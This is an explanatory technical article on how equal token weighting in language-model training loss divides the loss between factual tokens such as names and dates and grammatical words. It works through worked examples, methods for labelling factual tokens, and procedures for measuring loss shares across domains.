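# Equal token weights in language model training and the share of the loss that falls on facts

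## How the training loss adds up over the tokens of a text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting text. The model goes through a passage from left to right and at every step assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The training procedure compares these probabilities with the actual text, combines the errors into a single number called the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss. Training usually gives every token the same weight, so the error on "of" counts as much as the error on a date of birth. Some researchers suspect that this uniform weighting contributes to language models' familiar tendency to write fluent, grammatical text with wrong names, dates and numbers.

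### Tokens and their probabilities

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts a text into tokens before the model receives it. A common method for deciding where to cut is byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, put the resulting vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Most English words are single tokens, rarer words take several, and a full stop is usually its own token. Numbers tend to be split into chunks of three digits, so "1867" may become "186" and "7". *Date Fragments* (2025) points out that standard tokenizers routinely break up calendar dates in this way.

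At each position the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. When a chatbot writes, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. During training, the model always receives the real preceding tokens, even where they differ from the token it rated most likely, so its error on the seventh token of a sentence is measured with the first six correct.

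### From one token to the average

The per-token loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, 0.1 gives 2.30 and 0.001 gives 6.91. The loss does not depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over other tokens. If the text reads "born in Warsaw" and the model gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2, the loss is the same whether the other 0.8 was on the false "Kraków" or the true "Poland".

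For a text of T tokens, training adds up the per-token losses and divides by T:

L = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token T)]

Each p here is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. This is the form in Jurafsky and Martin's later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), and the equal weights sit in the factor 1/T, which is the same for every term. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, make the choice visible by writing a token weight w in front of each logarithm:

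L = −(1/T) × [w₁ ln p(token 1) + w₂ ln p(token 2) + … + w_T ln p(token T)]

In ordinary training, every weight w equals 1. Doubling all the weights would double the loss but leave each token's share of it unchanged, so only the ratios between weights can favour one kind of token over another. Li and Larson's team therefore rescales its weights to average 1.

A short sentence shows how the sum behaves. The probabilities below are invented, and the sentence stands at the start of a document.

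| Token | Invented probability | Per-token loss (nats) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | 0.001 | 6.91 | 42% |
| Curie | 0.5 | 0.69 | 4% |
| was | 0.25 | 1.39 | 8% |
| born | 0.1 | 2.30 | 14% |
| in | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1% |
| Warsaw | 0.2 | 1.61 | 10% |
| in | 0.5 | 0.69 | 4% |
| 1867 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 14% |
| . | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1% |

The total loss is about 16.3 nats, or 1.82 per token. The function words (grammatical words, here "was" and the two "in"s) and the full stop make up 44% of the tokens and 15% of the loss. "Warsaw" and "1867" make up 22% of the tokens and 24% of the loss. All four name and number tokens together make up 70% of the loss, but most of that comes from "Marie", because a document can open in thousands of ways and the model had no way to predict that this one would be about Marie Curie.

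*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that the loss includes the first token of a document only if a special start marker precedes it, because otherwise there is nothing to predict it from. Without the marker, the sum leaves out "Marie" and covers eight predicted tokens, for a total of 9.4 nats. The share of "Warsaw" and "1867" then rises from 24% to 41%, although the model predicts both exactly as well as before.

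The same bookkeeping works for any division of a text. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) proves it for sentences: the average loss of a passage equals the average losses of its sentences, each weighted by the sentence's fraction of the tokens. Put kinds of token in place of sentences and the rule becomes

loss share = token share × (average loss of that kind ÷ average loss of the whole text)

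"Warsaw" and "1867" have an average loss of 1.96 nats, compared with 1.82 for the whole sentence, so they make up 22% of the tokens but 24% of the loss. The function words and the full stop average 0.63 nats and make up 44% of the tokens but only 15% of the loss. With uniform weighting, each kind of token therefore contributes to the loss in proportion to how often it occurs and how badly the model predicts it.

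Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. For the Curie sentence it is about 6.1, as if the model had been choosing among six equally likely tokens at every step. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities across different tokenizers, and the Curie sentence shows why. If the tokenizer split the year into "186", with probability 0.125, and "7", with probability 0.8, the two probabilities would multiply to 0.1, so the total loss would stay at 16.3 nats. But the perplexity would fall to 5.1, because the loss would be averaged over ten tokens instead of nine. The place and the year would make up 30% of the tokens instead of 22%, but still 24% of the loss.

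Token weights can also become unequal when a model trains on more than one text. Models train on batches, which are groups of texts processed together, and the summed loss is usually divided by the number of tokens in the batch. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) points out that a token in a small batch therefore gets a larger coefficient than a token in a big one. Averaging each text separately also makes the weights unequal. Suppose one text has 10 tokens and another has 90. If the software averages the loss over all the tokens together, each has a weight of 1/100. If it averages each text separately and then averages the two results, a token in the short text has a weight of 1/20, nine times the 1/180 of a token in the long one. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on turning open language models into assistants, traces a gap in performance largely to unintended weighting of this sort. Summing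 the losses instead of averaging them restored equal weights. The problem does not arise when every batch holds the same number of tokens, as is usual in pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text).

### The claim under test

Some researchers think equal weights give facts too little of the training signal. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, object that models train uniformly on every token although the later part of a sentence matters more to whether it is true. Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, suspect that inherently noisy tokens drown out the signal from factual ones. Li and colleagues argue more broadly that uniform weighting lets frequent, uninformative tokens dominate learning, though they aimed to reduce word-for-word memorisation, not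 falsehood.

*HalluEntity* (2025) gives some reason to look at individual tokens. It reports on biographies written by ChatGPT in which each small unit of text is labelled true or hallucinated (made up by the model). Outside named entities such as people, places and dates, 18.2% of the material was hallucinated, and the rate for named entities was nearly double that. Errors were also concentrated towards the ends of sentences, with 9% in the first six words and 36% in the last six. People's names had a lower rate than other entities, 13.4%, probably because the prompts had supplied them. This pattern is consistent with the claim but is only weak evidence for it. Few words can truthfully complete "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in", while almost any word can begin a sentence, so errors would be concentrated in the same places under any weighting.

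A competing explanation for factual errors does not involve the token weights. The loss measures how well the model predicts the training text, and Jurafsky and Martin note that nothing in this kind of training enforces truth. If a web page wrongly gives Curie's birth year as 1868, weighting the year more heavily would train the model more strongly to repeat the error.

### Four meanings of "a small share"

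People who say that facts get a small share of the training signal may mean any of four quantities, and each has a different value for the Curie sentence.

The place and the year are two of the nine tokens, but a minority of the tokens can still account for most of the loss. If the claim means only that factual tokens are a minority, it is close to a truism about English, since every statement also needs grammatical words.

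"Warsaw" and "1867" account for a slightly larger share of the loss than of the tokens, and the function words account for a far smaller one, so grammar does not swamp the facts in this sentence. Even a small share of the loss would not prove that training neglects the facts, because the loss on a fact also falls as the model learns it. If the model learned the year well enough to give "1867" a probability of 0.99, the loss on that token would drop to 0.01 nats and its share would be close to zero.

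Part of any loss is unavoidable, because the text could have continued in several ways and even a perfect predictor could not tell which. The rest is learnable loss, which training can still remove. Consider, again with invented figures, a predictor with access to Curie's whole biography. It still gives "Marie" a probability of 0.001, since the biography does not reveal that the document will be about her. It might give "Warsaw" 0.5, because the writer could have put "Poland" or the year there, and "1867" 0.9. If it does no better than the model on the other tokens, the learnable loss is 3.1 of the 16.3 nats. All of it falls on the place and the year, though these facts account for only a quarter of the total loss.

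Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial world in which the two parts separate cleanly. Their sentences have the form "Ann's mother's birthplace is Rome", in a tiny language with one token per name and relation. Every person or thing has ten relations, so ten continuations are equally likely after "Ann's mother's", and even a perfect predictor has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, on the next token. The answer after "is" follows from the facts, so a perfect predictor has no loss there.

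Conversely, facts can account for a large share of the loss but almost none of the part that training can reduce. In a report of last night's match, for example, the score is a factual token with a high loss that training on earlier text could not have lowered.

The last quantity is the gradient, the set of slopes that tell the training procedure how far and in which direction to move each parameter. At the level of the scores it has a simple form. A token that the model gave probability p pushes its own score up by 1 − p. That push can never exceed 1, whereas the loss has no upper limit. "Marie" has ten times the loss of "Curie" but only twice the push, 0.999 against 0.5. The shares shift accordingly:

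| Tokens | Share of tokens | Share of loss | Share of learnable loss | Share of the push on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw, 1867 | 22% | 24% | 100% | 30% |
| Marie, Curie | 22% | 47% | 0% | 26% |
| born | 11% | 14% | 0% | 16% |
| was, in, in, full stop | 44% | 15% | 0% | 29% |

On this measure, the function words and the full stop nearly match the two facts, although their share of the loss was clearly smaller. The last column is still a simplification, because tokens push the parameters in different directions, and these pushes can reinforce one another or cancel. Some texts follow "Marie Curie was born in" with a city and others with a year. Once the model's probabilities match the frequencies of the two, the pushes cancel on average over many texts, but not within any one batch, and the remainder is noise. Hu and Mitchell's group puts forward this version of the claim. It could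 be true even if facts held most of the learnable loss, and counting tokens or adding up nats would not show it.

Zhang and Chen's experiments suggest that such interference occurs, at least on a small scale. They asked their models two-step questions, such as the birthplace of Ann's mother, where no two-step training sentence had used that mother as its middle link. With one design, removing the parts of the gradient that depended on which sentences happened to be in the training set raised average peak accuracy from 78% to 93%, although accuracy still declined later in training. A second design failed on these questions until they removed one target from the loss, the relation that follows "Ann's mother's". Its accuracy then peaked at 81% to 98% in four runs before falling to 13% or less. At that position the network had to work out who the mother was, but the loss trained it to predict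 the relation. The purpose-built models had about 3.4 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a commercial chatbot, and the questions tested whether they could combine facts, which is harder than reciting one.

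## Marking the tokens that carry facts

To measure the share of the loss that falls on facts, researchers must label every token as factual or not. A token is factual if replacing it with a plausible alternative would change whether the statement is true. Factual tokens are typically parts of names, dates or numbers. Nobody can apply this test by hand to billions of tokens, so researchers use automatic methods instead, which pick out quite different sets of words.

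### Parts of speech and named entities

A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on. It takes little compute and separates function words from content words well. In *LargePiG*, Sun, Si and colleagues (2024) used spaCy, a free language-processing library, to count words in a benchmark of English search queries. They found 33,849 function words (auxiliary verbs, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions) and 6,026 factual words (names of people, organisations and places, and dates), a ratio of 5.6 to 1. Only 228 of the function words were distinct, compared with 3,263 of the factual words, so each distinct function word occurred 148 times on average and each distinct factual word less than twice.

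These counts do not give a token share, because the two lists leave out main verbs, adjectives and most nouns. Search queries also differ from running prose, so the ratio may not carry over to a training corpus. In a second test, Sun's team deleted either factual words or an equal number of function words from sentences, then measured how similar in meaning each sentence stayed to the original, where 1 means identical. The score was 0.77 without the factual words and 0.93 without the function words. So names and dates carry more meaning than function words, but the team did not compare them with other content words.

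Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SH2*, examined which parts of speech are hardest to predict for LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took 1,000 news articles, picked out the words to which the model gave the lowest probabilities (from the hardest 1% to the hardest 10%), and calculated for each part of speech

concentration = (its words among the hardest fraction) ÷ (that fraction × all its words)

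A value of 1 means that the part of speech is as common among the hard words as anywhere else. Adjectives, nouns, proper nouns, adverbs and inflected verbs were more concentrated among the hard words than conjunctions, determiners and prepositions. Prepositions outnumbered superlative adjectives by 60 to 1 in the articles but by only 10 to 1 among the hardest 1% of words, so a superlative was about six times as likely as a preposition to be among those hardest words. Part of speech is therefore related to difficulty, but a hard word does not necessarily carry a fact. An adjective can be hard to predict because the writer could have chosen a dozen others. Tags also do not distinguish a noun that states a fact ("chemist") from one that does not ("way"), and weighting tokens by part of speech alone has worked badly in training.

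Named-entity recognition comes closer to what most people mean by a factual token. A recogniser finds phrases that name a person, organisation, place or date, and a search pattern finds any remaining digits. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) combines these tools to mark four classes of token: words that match a known correct answer, entities found by spaCy, numbers found by a pattern, and function words identified by part-of-speech rules. Some training schemes use similar tools to mask names and dates.

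This method misses the many facts that contain no name or number. For example, a biography that calls a physicist a botanist is wrong, but a named-entity recogniser would not mark either word. In the HalluEntity biographies, which ChatGPT wrote, 73.8% of the words were outside named entities (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*). Together with the error rates given earlier, this means that more than half of the false words were outside named entities. Common nouns were false 33.6% of the time, proper nouns 30.9%, adjectives 28.9% and prepositions 11.7%.

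### Entity linking and coreference

An entity linker works out which thing a name refers to, for instance whether "Buffalo" means the city or the football team. Coreference resolution groups expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Buffalo Bills", "the team" and "their". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) used both methods, along with Wikipedia's own hyperlinks, to mark mentions of entities across the whole English edition. The marking took five days on eight high-end processors and covered about 400 million mentions in 3.6 billion tokens.

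LMEnt's 400 million mentions equal 11% of the number of tokens in Wikipedia, but the share of tokens that are factual could be higher or lower. A mention is a stretch of characters and can cover several tokens. If the average mention had three tokens and none overlapped, mentions would cover a third of the corpus. Some do overlap, as in "John R. Oishei Children's Hospital in Buffalo", which mentions both a hospital and a city. The mentions also include pronouns and phrases like "the team", which rarely state a new fact. But they leave out some facts, because LMEnt ties each mention to an entry in the database Wikidata, which prices and percentages don't have.

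Gottesman and colleagues checked 112 mentions by hand and found three errors (2.7%). In one, the software had linked an Australian outlaw, George Kilroy, to a science-fiction story. With a sample of this size, the true error rate could plausibly be between 1% and 8%. All 112 were mentions the software had found, so the check does not measure how many it missed. These tools are useful for measuring the loss mainly because they identify which names have already appeared in the text.

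### Rarity and low probability

Li and colleagues derive their token weights from TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's frequency in a document by the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, this logarithm is 0.7 for a word that occurs in half of them and 11.5 for a word that occurs in ten. The score requires no grammatical analysis, works in any language, and gives a scale instead of a yes or no. The LargePiG counts suggest that it separates names from function words because function words recur far more often.

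But rare words such as "lugubrious" don't always carry facts, and many facts consist of common words such as "two", "May" and "north". The frequency half of the formula can also favor words that are easy to predict. In an article about Marie Curie, "Curie" gets a very high score because it recurs in every paragraph, although the model can copy it after the first mention. And if the tokenizer splits "1867" into "186" and "7", the second piece gets a low score because it is a common token.

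Another approach is to mark the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. Kai and colleagues use it to choose words for the model to reread before it answers. In their examples, it misses some facts and marks some words that carry none. A news article reported that Anne Frank died of typhus at the age of 15, and the models gave "typhus" and "15" high probabilities, presumably because they had memorised these facts. In another article, "All", "on" and "in" had low probabilities because a sentence or clause can begin in many ways.

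This method is circular as a way to measure the loss share. If "factual" means "badly predicted", factual tokens have a high loss by definition, and a fact drops out of the class as soon as the model learns it. The method also does not locate falsehoods well. Yeh and colleagues tested whether low probability picks out the false entities in the ChatGPT biographies, using probabilities from the open model Llama-3-8B. Low probability scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that also used a keyword filter, word rarity and the scores of earlier words reached 0.78, though the comparison does not show which of these additions helped.

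### Extracting checkable claims

A language model can also split a text into short claims, which a program then matches to the original tokens, as in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). Yeh and colleagues give the example "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", which yields one claim about the date and one about the place. The date is true and the place is false, so the two phrases receive different labels. Claims can cover facts stated in ordinary words, which named-entity recognition misses. The training method BALTO relies on claim labels.

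The hard part is matching the claims back to the tokens, because an extracted claim is usually a paraphrase. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) note in *MUCH* that the 2024 fact-checking pipeline could not match about 5% of its claims to the text. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this problem by first restoring the original wording. It also has the model review each text several times, because a single review is noisy. A token can also belong to several claims. In the Curie sentence, "Curie" is part of both the claim about the place and the claim about the year.

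A simpler method is to ask the model which words carry the facts. *Collaborative decoding of critical tokens for boosting factuality of large language models* (2024) reports that even Llama 2 and Mistral, two older open models, could pick out the few words on which the factuality of an answer depends. Picking out these words does not require checking whether the answer is correct, so the method works on any text.

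In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet mark entities in generated text and check them on the web. A human annotator agreed with 84% of its verdicts on 50 entities. When the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the system caught 729 (81%) but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. These rates combine mistakes in marking with mistakes in fact-checking, so the marking alone was probably more accurate.

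### Four errors that recur

Tokenizers split many names into pieces, and the later pieces are often easy to predict. In the articles that Kai and colleagues examined, "nesday" (from "Wednesday") and the "CC" of "ICC" had high probabilities because few other continuations were plausible after the first piece. Averaging over the pieces therefore makes such a word look easier to predict than it was. Keeping only the first piece would not solve the problem, because the last piece of a year may be the one that matters. Obeso and colleagues point out that in "born in 2002" perhaps only the "02" is wrong. It is safer to add up the losses of all the pieces.

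A name may also repeat one given earlier in the text. Once a biography has introduced Pierre Curie, predicting a later "Pierre" may require no knowledge of the world. Every tagger and recogniser gives both mentions the same label, which inflates the number of tokens counted as factual and lowers their average loss.

The subject of a statement needs to be distinguished from its answer slot, where the new information appears. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", "Marie" only sets the topic, while "Warsaw" gives the new information. The roles are reversed in "Warsaw was the birthplace of Marie Curie", but a recogniser still marks the same two names. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the related point that "Boston is in the US" becomes true or false only after "in the". Language models can find these roles, at least in short texts. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*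 (2026), GPT-4o identified the subject in question-answer pairs with 99.9% accuracy and the answer with 96.6%. The researchers allowed up to five attempts per example and dropped the failures, so results on ordinary prose would probably be worse.

Marking only the answer gives a far smaller class. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), a token picked at random from a generated answer had only a 3.9% chance of being part of the correct answer. The published counts differ widely, partly because of the texts and partly because of the markers:

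| Text | What counts as factual | Count |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT biographies | words in named entities | 26% of words |
| ChatGPT biographies | proper nouns and numbers | 23% of words |
| Search queries | names and dates | 18 per 100 function words |
| English Wikipedia | entity mentions, including pronouns | 11 mentions per 100 tokens |
| Generated answers to questions | the correct answer | 3.9% of tokens |

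A statement's truth can also depend on small words. Replacing "before" with "after", or deleting "not" or "only", can make a true sentence false, yet a part-of-speech tagger may classify all of these as grammatical words. Obeso's system flagged a passage about a treaty that was "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and the senator are real, so any error would be in "never", "ratified" or "due to", none of which is a name.

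### The objection that truth belongs to whole statements

Dentan and colleagues argue that labelling single tokens as true or false is arbitrary. One of their examples is a wrong price split into the tokens "$", "1", "," and "699". The dollar sign and the comma could also appear in the correct price, so neither label clearly fits them. They label short phrases instead, using a program that starts a new phrase at function words and punctuation marks.

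The objection holds if each token must have a truth value, but measuring the loss on facts doesn't require that. The losses on the four tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole price, given the text before it. Suppose they are 0.4, 1.6, 0.1 and 4.6 nats, or 6.7 in total. Marking only "1" and "699" as factual would halve the number of factual tokens but still capture 6.2 nats, or 93% of the loss. The share of the loss that falls on facts can therefore stay fairly stable even when the share of tokens marked as factual changes a lot.

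Token marking can measure how well a model predicts the words that fill in a fact and how much of the training loss falls on those words, but not whether the statement is true. It works poorly for facts that lie in the relation between several words, as in the sentence about the Senate. For those facts, the whole clause is a better unit.

### A marking procedure

A usable procedure assigns each token to exactly one class, so that the shares add up to 100%, and does not use the losses of the model under study.

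1. Run a named-entity recogniser on the raw text, and add a pattern for digits, months and number words. Store each result by its first and last character.
2. Use coreference resolution, or a plain text search, to flag names that have already appeared in the text the model can see.
3. Ask a language model to copy out the words in each sentence that answer a question raised by the earlier words. Accept only exact copies, repeat the request three times and keep what at least two runs agree on. This step can also find ordinary words such as "chemist".
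4. Put words such as "not", "never", "only", "before" and "after" in a class of their own.
5. Tokenize the text and match tokens to the stored characters. Count any overlap as a match, because many tokens include the space before a word. Where classes compete, let the answer class win.
6. Sort the remaining tokens into function words, other content words and punctuation.

It is best to report the loss share for both a narrow and a broad class of fact tokens. In the Curie sentence, the narrow class contains "Warsaw" and "1867". The broad class adds "Marie" and "Curie", which raises the loss share from 24% to 70%. Answers that repeat an earlier name are best reported separately.

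Two people can estimate the error rate by applying the replacement test to random samples of both marked and unmarked tokens, without seeing which are marked. They should answer only yes or no. Dentan and colleagues first allowed a neutral answer too, but dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements. Their annotators judged about 350 claims an hour, so 600 tokens might take each person about two hours.

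Suppose the procedure marks 15% of all tokens. The annotators confirm that 90% of a sample of 200 marked tokens are factual, but also find that 5% of a sample of 400 unmarked tokens are. The corrected token share is 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.85 × 0.05, or about 18%, with a sampling error of roughly two percentage points. The procedure has found only about three quarters of the factual tokens, because the unmarked group is so large that 5% of it is a substantial number of tokens. The loss share needs the same correction, with each sampled token weighted by its loss. That estimate is less certain, since a few missed tokens with very high losses can change it considerably.

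A second way to check the procedure is to change one fact in each of several hundred sentences, such as a city, a profession or the word "before", and count how often the procedure had marked the word that changed. This gives a separate miss rate for each kind of fact. Obeso and colleagues ran a similar check.

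## Measuring how much of the loss falls on each kind of token

Once every token has a label, a single run of the model over the text supplies everything that the loss-share formula given earlier requires:

loss share = token share × (average loss of the kind ÷ average loss of the whole text)

Suppose a sample of a million tokens has an average loss of 2.5 nats and contains 60,000 answer tokens with an average loss of 4.0. The answer tokens have a token share of 6% and a loss share of 0.06 × 4.0 ÷ 2.5, or 9.6%. The ratio of their average loss to the sample's, here 1.6, shows how much harder they are to predict than the average token. It is best to report all three numbers, because a loss share of 10% can come from a common kind of token that the model predicts well or a rare kind that it predicts badly.

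### Running the measurement

1. Pick documents that the model has not trained on, with news, code, web pages and so on in the same proportions as in the training data.
2. Run the model over each document separately, with a start marker in front, and save the loss and the character positions of every token.
3. Attach the labels by character position, add up the losses of each kind and divide by the total loss.
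4. Check that the shares add up to 100%, and that the total loss divided by the number of tokens matches the average that the software reports.

The first step needs care because a model that has memorised a page predicts its names and dates too well. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, introduced Paloma, a collection of test texts from 546 domains such as single websites, discussion forums and programming languages. Before training their own models, they deleted training documents that shared a paragraph with the test texts, which removed at most 2.8% of any corpus. People who test another company's model can't do this and may have to use text published after the model's training ended. The measured loss on names is then too high, because the newer text contains names the model has never seen. Anyone who trains a model can avoid both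 problems by recording the per-token losses during a single pass through the data, since the loss on each new batch is computed before the model learns from it.

Magnusson and colleagues run the model on one document at a time because it can pick up information from unrelated documents in the same input. They split long documents into chunks that do not overlap, so the first words of each chunk have almost no context and their loss is inflated. Overlapping chunks avoid this but take more compute.

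### Word pieces and repeated names

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) adds up the losses of a word's pieces, which changes the average loss but not the loss share. If a surname's three pieces have losses of 6.0, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, the word has a loss of 6.6 nats, but its tokens average only 2.2. *Ask a Local* (2025) uses only the hardest piece of each word, which here has a loss of 6.0 nats. That suits its purpose of comparing models with different tokenizers, but it leaves out part of the loss, so the shares would no longer add up to 100%.

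Spaces cause a smaller error. Most tokenizers attach the space between two words to the start of the second word, so the loss for predicting that "Warsaw" has ended is counted on the next token. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces can then give word probabilities that add up to more than 1, and that part of the loss lands on the wrong word. If the model gave a probability of 0.7 to a space after "Warsaw" and 0.3 to a comma, an apostrophe or a further piece, 0.36 nats of the loss on the following "in" belong to "Warsaw". Moving that amount back hardly changes the total loss, but it can shift loss from function words to the names before them. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) shows that the simple product is correct for tokenizers that mark the end of a word instead of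 the beginning.

How much easier a repeated name is to predict can be seen in news articles. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model with 287 million parameters on news up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They picked out 287 words that had become much more common in the meantime, such as "Ardern" and "Novichok". Converted from perplexity to nats, the average losses were:

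| Word | Average loss per word (nats) |
|---|---|
| All words | 3.1 |
| New word, first mention in the article | 6.5 |
| New word, second mention, with the first still in the model's memory | 4.3 |
| New word, second mention, with the first no longer in memory | 7.9 |

A repeated name was much easier to predict than a new one but still harder than the average word. The model could copy the name from earlier in the article, but it still had to predict when the writer would use it again. Dropping repeated names from the count would therefore discard substantial loss that has little to do with knowledge.

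The new words occurred 87,636 times in 24,000 articles of about 550 words each, so they made up 0.7% of all words. Their average loss over all mentions was 4.7 nats. A rough estimate from the formula is that they accounted for about 1% of the loss.

### Domains and sampling error

The loss share of facts differs between an encyclopedia and a chat forum, so a single figure needs a stated mixture of texts. Suppose a quarter of the training tokens come from an encyclopedia with an average loss of 2 nats, where facts account for 40% of the loss. The rest come from forums with an average loss of 3 nats, where facts account for 10%. The overall share is

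(0.25 × 2 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 3 × 0.10) ÷ (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 3) = 15%

The plain average of the two shares is 25%. Weighting the average by the number of tokens gives 17.5%, which is still too high because forum tokens have a higher loss.

One badly predicted domain can distort the result. In Paloma, the same model had a perplexity of 14 (2.6 nats per token) on one collection of scientific papers and 391,171 (12.9 nats per token) on another. The second collection contained large amounts of typesetting code, which the model had probably seldom seen because it had trained only on filtered web pages. If such text made up a tenth of a sample and the rest had a loss of 2.6 nats per token, it would account for more than a third of the total loss. Researchers should therefore report results by domain before combining them.

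To decide how much text to use, Magnusson and colleagues drew 20 random samples of each candidate size from a web corpus and measured how much the perplexity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model varied among them. They set targets of a million tokens per source and 100,000 per domain. They warn that a domain of books may then contain only a few dozen documents.

That warning matters for confidence intervals, because tokens from the same document are not independent. An article about one obscure politician may contain the same difficult name thirty times. The calculation should therefore treat the document as the unit. For each document i, compute

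eᵢ = (loss on the kind in document i) − (loss share × total loss of document i)

The standard error of the loss share is then approximately the square root of the sum of the squared eᵢ, divided by the total loss of the sample. With 400 documents averaging 1,500 nats of total loss, and with eᵢ typically around 150 nats, it comes to 3,000 ÷ 600,000, or half a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about one percentage point either side of the estimate. A bootstrap gives a similar interval without the formula. Each of a thousand rounds draws 400 documents from the sample at random with replacement and recomputes the share, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. A comparison of two models should use the same draws for both. Neither interval accounts for mistakes in the labels, which need the correction described earlier.

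### Numerals, nouns and names in older models

Breakdowns of the loss by grammatical category come mainly from older and far smaller models. Their exact numbers are outdated, but they show how strongly the result can depend on the model's design.

Spithourakis and Riedel (2018), in *Numeracy for Language Models*, trained small recurrent networks (an earlier design that processes text one word at a time) on records from the London Chest Hospital and on paragraphs from scientific papers. They chose texts that refer to tables, so that the numbers would carry information. They reported perplexity separately for words and numerals, and taking logarithms yields the loss shares:

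| Text and model | Token share of numerals | Average loss on numerals (nats) | Average loss on all tokens (nats) | Loss share of numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical, standard model | 4.3% | 11.0 | 2.2 | 22% |
| Clinical, combined model | 4.3% | 5.3 | 1.8 | 13% |
| Scientific, standard model | 4.0% | 15.1 | 4.4 | 14% |
| Scientific, combined model | 4.0% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 6% |

The standard model had a fixed vocabulary, with only 1,000 items for the clinical records. It treated any number outside that vocabulary as "unknown", and the evaluation spread the probability of "unknown" evenly over all the unseen numbers. Without that adjustment, numerals would account for only 7% of the loss in the clinical records, because predicting "unknown" is easy. The combined model could produce a familiar number, write a new one digit by digit or draw a value from a smooth distribution. Current models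 also build numbers from pieces, so they resemble the combined model more closely. Even in the combined model, numerals' share of the loss was 1.6 to 3 times their share of the tokens.

The share of the loss that falls on each kind of token also depends on how much context the model has. In *Larger-Context Language Modelling with Recurrent Neural Network* (2015), Wang and Cho gave recurrent networks up to eight preceding sentences of a film review or news article. Predictions improved most for nouns and adjectives, followed by verbs, while conjunctions, determiners and pronouns became slightly harder to predict. Measuring the loss on isolated sentences would therefore overstate the share that falls on content words.

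Wang and Cho's figures cannot be used in the loss-share formula because they are averages of individual words' perplexities, not of their losses. Two words with losses of 1 and 7 nats have an average loss of 4 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity of 55. The average of their perplexities is 550, and nearly all of it comes from the harder word.

Lazaridou and colleagues show how an average can hide large changes on factual words. They compared their model, whose training data ended in 2017, with one trained on the same amount of news that included 2018 and 2019. On the later articles, the outdated model's perplexity was 22.45 and the other's was 21.11, a difference of only 0.06 nats per word. The outdated model's disadvantage grew fastest on proper nouns and numbers over the two test years, but common nouns, the most frequent part of speech, contributed most to the overall trend. A model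 with 448 million parameters had a lower loss but became outdated just as fast. In a separate closed-book test about who held government posts in 2019, models whose training data ended in earlier years were substantially less accurate.

### Frequent vocabulary items hold half the loss

Magnusson and colleagues also broke down the loss by vocabulary item, meaning each distinct token in the tokenizer's vocabulary. They ran Pythia-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on text from the 100 websites with the most pages in the web corpus C4. Frequent items had a low average loss, but they occurred so often that their total loss was high. About 5% of the items, or about 2,500 out of around 50,000, accounted for roughly half of the loss. The pattern was similar for other models and texts.

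The study used a token's position in the tokenizer's vocabulary as a measure of its frequency. Tokens that were more common in the text used to build the tokenizer come earlier, but the correlation between position and frequency in the test texts was only moderate, at −0.52. The measured relation between frequency and loss is therefore less precise than it would be if frequency had been counted directly.

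*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) also finds that a few thousand common words largely determine the average loss. Kim enlarged the vocabulary from 24,000 to 196,000 items while keeping the data and compute fixed. The loss fell almost entirely because the 2,500 most frequent words became easier to predict, while the loss on rare words rose. Enlarging the model with a fixed vocabulary also lowered the loss on frequent words. The 2,500 words covered about 75% of the tokens in the benchmarks used to test the models. If Paloma's 2,500 items also covered 75% of their text, their average loss would be two thirds of the overall average, and the average for the remaining tokens would be twice the overall average. This comparison is rough because Kim counted words and Magnusson's team counted tokens.

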